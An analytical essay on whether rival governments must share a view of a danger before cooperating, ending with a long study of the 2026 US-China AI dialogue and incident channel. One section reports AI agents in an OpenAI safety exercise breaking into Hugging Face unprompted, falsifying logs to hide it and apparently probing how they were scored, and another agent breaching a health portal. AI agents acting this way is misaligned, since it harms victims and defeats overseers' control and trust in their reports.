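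The results may be too pessimistic for two great powers because the experiment had ten players. Under threshold uncertainty, an expensive chip cost €1 and was worth €2 to the group, but only €0.20 to its buyer because ten people shared the benefit. If two people had shared the €2, the buyer would have recovered the full €1. Two powers that cause most of a danger between them, and would suffer most of the harm, have less reason to free ride than ten players do.

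Rivalry makes cooperation harder. The game gave the students no reason to mind if others earned more, but a government that fears its rival may refuse a deal that benefits both if the rival would benefit more. It may also accept a risk to itself to stay ahead.

### Rivals who hold opposite beliefs

The students in these experiments shared the same uncertainty, but rival governments may each be confident of something the other denies, as the Soviet and American governments were about the value of biological weapons. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about such disagreements.

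The chip game can be adapted to show how opposite beliefs might affect cooperation, though Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this. Suppose everyone accepts that the threshold is 150 chips, but the students disagree about the size of the loss. A student who gives nothing saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in payments, so contributing is worthwhile for anyone who expects a loss of at least €5.25. If half the group expected to lose €7 and the other half €100, all ten would still have a reason to contribute.

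Disagreement about the threshold harms cooperation much more. A student who is sure that 120 chips are enough gives nothing, because the other nine will put in 135. A student who is sure that the group needs 200 also gives nothing, thinking that 150 would be wasted. In this game, rivals could cooperate despite very different views of how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they nearly agreed on what would prevent it.

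Each student would also need to expect the others to pay. Someone who expects to lose €100 will still keep the money if the others seem to think the danger is trivial, since one person's chips cannot fill the pot. The students therefore don't need to share the same belief about the loss, but each has to know that the others take it seriously enough to act. This requires some agreement about the threat, but much less than a shared assessment of it.

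Formal models in which players hold opposing beliefs are rarer than models in which they share the same uncertainty. Most game theory relies on the common prior assumption, under which players who had the same information would believe the same things. People who expect an international panel of experts to bring rivals together make a similar assumption, that the same evidence will produce the same view. Helm (1998), in *International Cooperation Behind the Veil of Uncertainty*, dropped the common prior assumption because he found it doubtful for countries with different cultures and scientific traditions. In his model, countries can use uncertainty to hide other motives. A government that would pay heavily for a treaty can say that it doubts the science, and the others cannot prove that the doubt is insincere.

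Helm applied the model to the first Sulphur Protocol, a 1985 agreement to cut the emissions that cause acid rain by 30 percent. Britain, whose power stations burned a lot of coal and whose emissions drifted towards Scandinavia, stayed out and said the science was unsettled. Kolstad reads Helm's model as support for the veil of uncertainty, since its two countries cooperate when neither knows its own position and don't when both do. The model therefore supports the view that uncertainty can make countries alike enough to agree, and also the view that it can give a reluctant country an excuse.

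The history of public health offers the best support for the view that opposed beliefs block cooperation. Kolstad cites the economist Richard Cooper, who studied treaties against infectious disease and concluded that governments are unlikely to cooperate regularly while they disagree about how their actions lead to results. European governments first met in 1851 to agree on quarantine rules against cholera, but they disagreed about whether the disease passed from person to person. No convention came into force until the 1890s, after the German doctor Robert Koch had identified the bacterium that causes it. But Britain, which doubted that quarantine worked, also had the largest merchant fleet and would have lost the most from delays in port. As with sulphur, it is hard to separate the government's beliefs from its interests.

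Economic policy offers a counterexample, because governments can agree to coordinate it even when they disagree about how the economy works. In 1988 Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett studied what would happen if the United States and other industrial countries coordinated their policies while relying on different economic models. They used ten leading models, which gave different predictions for the effects of changing interest rates or spending. The governments could generally still find a package that each expected to benefit from. But when Frankel and Rockett tested every combination of models, coordinating monetary policy left the United States better off in only a little more than half of them. Governments with opposed beliefs could therefore reach an agreement that left them worse off. Kolstad treats such losses as a reason for governments to wait until they know more.

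Governments can sometimes use a disagreement to reach a deal. Suppose one is confident that a future test will reveal a danger and the other is equally confident that it won't. Both can sign a treaty whose limits take effect only if the test finds the danger, because each expects the result to favour its own position. The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius recommended such contingent agreements in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). The two sides don't have to agree about the danger, but they must agree on what would count as evidence of it, and neither can be allowed to control the test.

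## Whether the United States and China need a shared view of AI risk before they cooperate

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents involving it. The two governments are competing to build the most capable systems, and they have never published a joint account of how dangerous those systems are. Their agreement is an ongoing test of the claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate against it.

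People who worry about advanced AI fear several things. Criminals or terrorists could use it to make weapons or attack computer networks. Armies could let it start or escalate a war. AI systems could also act against the wishes of the people who run them and become hard to stop. A government can take one of these dangers seriously and dismiss the others, so two governments that both call AI dangerous may still disagree about most of the individual dangers.

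### A panel first or a narrow agreement first

Some people want scientists to settle the facts before governments negotiate. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They argued that lawmakers did not understand the technology well enough to regulate it and needed an independent expert body to tell them what it could do. Two bodies now do part of this work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads about a hundred experts who write the International AI Safety Report, which first appeared in full in January 2025. Later that year the UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel, which Velasco and colleagues see as a basis for consensus.

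The case for a panel applies Haas's reasoning to AI. It depends on scientists in the two countries reaching similar conclusions, and on governments trusting those conclusions more than they trust each other. There is some evidence that the scientists can agree. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement listing things that no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval or helping people make weapons of mass destruction.

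It is much more doubtful that governments will trust a panel. The United States and China disagree about the body that is supposed to help them reach a shared view. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

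Others would start with a narrow agreement and let a common view follow, if it ever does. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects no breakthroughs but thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two governments should put their incident channel into practice by aligning their definitions of AI accidents and deciding which ones they must report, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

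This position assumes that each government has its own reasons for wanting the narrow measure, and that officials who carry it out will learn what the other side fears. Its supporters can also argue that a shared assessment would take too long. The climate panel takes more than five years to complete each full assessment, and AI changes a great deal in one year. Defenders of a panel can answer that Bengio's group reports every year.

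Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University takes a position between the two. He told VOA that the easiest first step is to talk about how each country sees the risks. Like the supporters of a panel, he wants to start with assessment, but he expects officials to compare their views directly and does not make agreement a condition for anything else.

### One agreement with two names

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September each government published its own account of what they had agreed.

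The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. When journalists asked about the new term, the ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, but continued to call the technology AI. It also said all parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops, which suggests it did not think they had one yet.

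The two governments' different terms probably reflect only a difference in style, because Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. Many researchers use the word for a future AI far more capable than any human, and much of the fear of losing control concerns such a system. If the two governments had meant different things by their terms, they would have agreed to discuss different dangers. Each government kept its own term and accepted the same arrangement, much as Sunstein's judges accept a ruling for different reasons.

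Neither government had to accept new rules. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

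The governments also left most of the channel undefined. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both countries have institutes that study AI safety, but Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade, are in charge of the talks.

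### November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and he said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

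Governments can prevent a misunderstanding just by talking, as the Cold War hotline showed, but to guard against shared risks they have to agree at least roughly on what those risks are.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad, and the Chinese government objected. On 19 November Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

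The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version covers every military decision that involves AI, while the second covers only major operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the meeting mentions the understanding, so none settles which he meant. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention limits on military systems.

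Trump sounded more willing to accept AI rules than he had in September. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But he has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and in Shenzhen he called it "almost completely good".

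The dialogue itself is harder to trace. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese newspaper group UDN, reported that the next session would take place on 27 November, but it is not clear that it did. In early December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

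### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The understanding that Bessent announced resembles an earlier one. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was much narrower than Bessent's, but both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither agreement included a means of verification.

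Biden and Xi gave up almost nothing by agreeing on human control of nuclear launches. The United States had made this its policy in 2022, and the Chinese Communist Party, which keeps its nuclear forces under tight central command, had little reason to let AI control them. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, the statement was very shallow. Keeping humans involved in all military uses of AI would require both countries to give up far more, because armies want AI partly to act faster than their enemies. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought this advantage.

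In the Lima statement, the United States and China agreed on a point about AI without sharing a general view of its dangers. Their governments had held one round of talks on AI, in Geneva that May, and had published no joint assessment. They did share a view of the one danger the statement covered, since both thought that a machine should not be able to start a nuclear war. The statement is therefore compatible with the claim that rivals must agree on a danger before they cooperate against it. Rivals may need to agree only about the danger that their agreement covers, so the narrower the agreement, the less they have to agree on beforehand.

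### Did the summer's break-ins give both governments the same view?

The two governments may also have learned the same thing from events. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had been running them in a safety exercise. Nearly 700 of them took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Nobody had told the agents to break in. METR, which tests AI models, reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the exercise was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

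The break-ins cannot have started the talks, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold them. On 21 July, the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the plan for a September meeting. The break-ins could still have influenced what the governments agreed in September, when they added a channel for incidents to the dialogue they had promised in May. The timing is suggestive, but neither government has said the break-ins were the reason.

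Chinese commentators, by contrast, said that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI (Asia Times, 2026).

The two governments saw the same incidents from different positions. The company whose agents escaped was American, and so was their best-known victim, so Chinese officials did not have to explain a failure of their own. Bessent still places much of the danger in China. He said after Shenzhen that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using against computer networks. Chinese leaders could hardly accept a common policy of keeping the United States ahead.

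Officials' public statements are also weak evidence of what they fear. As in Fearon's model, each side has a reason to sound calm. Trump may be more worried than his phrase "almost completely good" suggests, and Chinese officials may also be more worried than they sound.

The available evidence suggests that the United States and China reached the agreement without a shared threat assessment. They have not adopted the same account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, how bad it would be or what would prevent it. But they seem to share the narrower belief that an AI system could do damage neither government intended, and that the injured side might mistake it for an attack. The break-ins made this much easier to believe. Because they were public, each government also knew that the other had heard of them, which private warnings from scientists could not have ensured.

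### What an alert would require

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the company would have to notice what its agent had done and tell an office in Washington before an alert could help. That office would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report to its counterpart in Beijing, and Chinese officials would then have to believe the report.

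The July attack shows how the first step can fail. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have known of an attack four days before Washington could explain it.

The second step depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. California already requires large developers to report some incidents to the state, but the United States has no comparable national law. China is still drafting a comprehensive AI law, and at the Hong Kong forum Gong Ke was still urging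 mandatory incident reporting.

Some shared understanding of AI matters most at the last step, when one government says its software acted on its own and the other must decide whether to believe it. Before 2026, that claim would have sounded like an excuse. The summer's incidents make it more believable, but a government could still pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. To tell the difference, Chinese investigators would need to know how AI agents fail and what traces those failures leave. Engineers from both countries could agree on that without agreeing on whether AI threatens humanity.

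### What history suggests each agreement needs

The earlier cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposed agreement on AI.

| Question | Answer for advanced AI | Agreements this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Can each side check the other? | Large data centres are visible, but software is not | Warnings; perhaps limits on very large computing sites |
| Is the danger point known? | No | Bans on particular uses; limits that depend on a test result |
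| Does a side gain from restraint whatever the other does? | Yes for testing and security, apparently not for slowing down | Exchange of testing methods |
| Do private firms hold the knowledge? | Mostly | Domestic reporting duties that supply an international channel |

#### Checking

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space. A very large AI data centre is also hard to hide, since it can use as much electricity as a city. But outside observers cannot tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers, and the owner can copy a finished model and run it elsewhere. Counting the machines in China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November chip rules were meant to restrict. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more, but they might also learn the methods that give the other side its lead.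 Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with inspections of military bases.

The promise about military decisions is even harder to check. A weapon that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The American government has not said whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, Centrum.cz noted. Liao warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations, and so be involved in decisions without really making them.

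An incident channel needs less checking because victims often notice attacks. If the United States failed to report an incident in China, Chinese officials might find out, and they would trust the next alert less.

#### The danger point

Nobody knows which capability, or what level of it, would make an AI system uncontrollable. Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. Nearly all of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed when they, too, did not know the threshold.

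People in both countries have tried to say where the danger lies. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that restrictions should target only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Their concerns are related, but neither proposal includes a number that officials could negotiate over. A scientific panel would be most useful here, provided it could narrow the uncertainty a good deal, because a slightly narrower range did not help in the experiments.

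Some agreements need no capability threshold. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons applies however capable AI becomes, and an alert follows an event that has already happened. Governments could also sign a contingent agreement that limits only models with a dangerous ability, if both trusted the test for it. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could lead to such an agreement, although he has not proposed limits. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recommends that the next talks cover a related subject, what developers must do before they release a system.

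#### Restraint that pays by itself

The United States could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because its leaders thought the weapons useless. Some restraint in AI is also worthwhile whatever a rival does. A company that keeps its AI agents from escaping a test protects itself from lawsuits and angry customers, and a government that requires testing before release protects its own citizens first. Rivals can easily agree on such measures, since neither loses if the other cheats. The agreements will also change little, though exchanging methods might improve each side's tests.

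At the Hong Kong forum, senior Chinese figures rejected calls from Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to slow the development of the most capable models. "Development is paramount," Gao said. Bessent's case for keeping the American lead implies much the same policy. Amodei's and Altman's companies both say that they slowed some of their work in 2026 without any promise from China, which shows that one side can hold back alone. But Altman said that doing so had been a real competitive disadvantage.

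The best argument for seeking a shared view of AI risk first is that it could change the kind of problem the two governments face. If each thinks the main danger is falling behind, they are in a prisoners' dilemma, and talks will not change that. If both came to believe that racing could produce a system neither could control, they might be in a coordination game. A shared view could therefore make a deep agreement possible when a narrow agreement would not lead to one. The governments would still need to know roughly how much restraint was enough, and each would need some way to see that the other was slowing down.

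#### Knowledge in private hands

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev bargained over, and they employed the people who understood them. Most of the people who understand the leading American AI models work for the companies that sell them, so Washington could alert Beijing to an escaped AI agent only if its developer had reported it.

Limited access to companies' research weakens the case for copying the climate panel. That panel assesses published research, while an AI panel would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose, unless governments forced them to disclose more. Its experts would also have to persuade people who suspect their motives. Gong said that the pace of AI should depend on evidence and market forces, not on powerful figures with vested interests.

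Private ownership is therefore a reason for national reporting laws, with an international channel to share the information they collect. Triolo suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutes, or in new regulatory bodies, could run the channel. The presidents can agree to create it, but their agreement alone would not supply it with information.

### Sceptics who see little room for more

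Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. After the May summit, *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, similarly concluded that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would limit risks without resolving the main conflicts.

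If these sceptics are right, rivalry is the obstacle, and neither a scientific panel nor a working alert system would remove it. The chip rules that Washington issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting fit their view. The history of arms control does too, since governments that hoped to win a race seldom agreed to stop it. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai are more hopeful and call the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising (Fudan University, 2026).

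McGuire said the talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tension rises, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. The channel could therefore be useful even if the sceptics are right about limits on AI development.

The channel's progress will be better evidence than the September announcement. Supporters of narrow agreements will have a good case if officials name the offices that will run the channel, agree on what counts as an incident and exchange a real alert while still disagreeing about the larger danger. If the talks stall over definitions, those who think a shared assessment must come first will say they expected it, but secrecy or another dispute over chips could also stall the talks.
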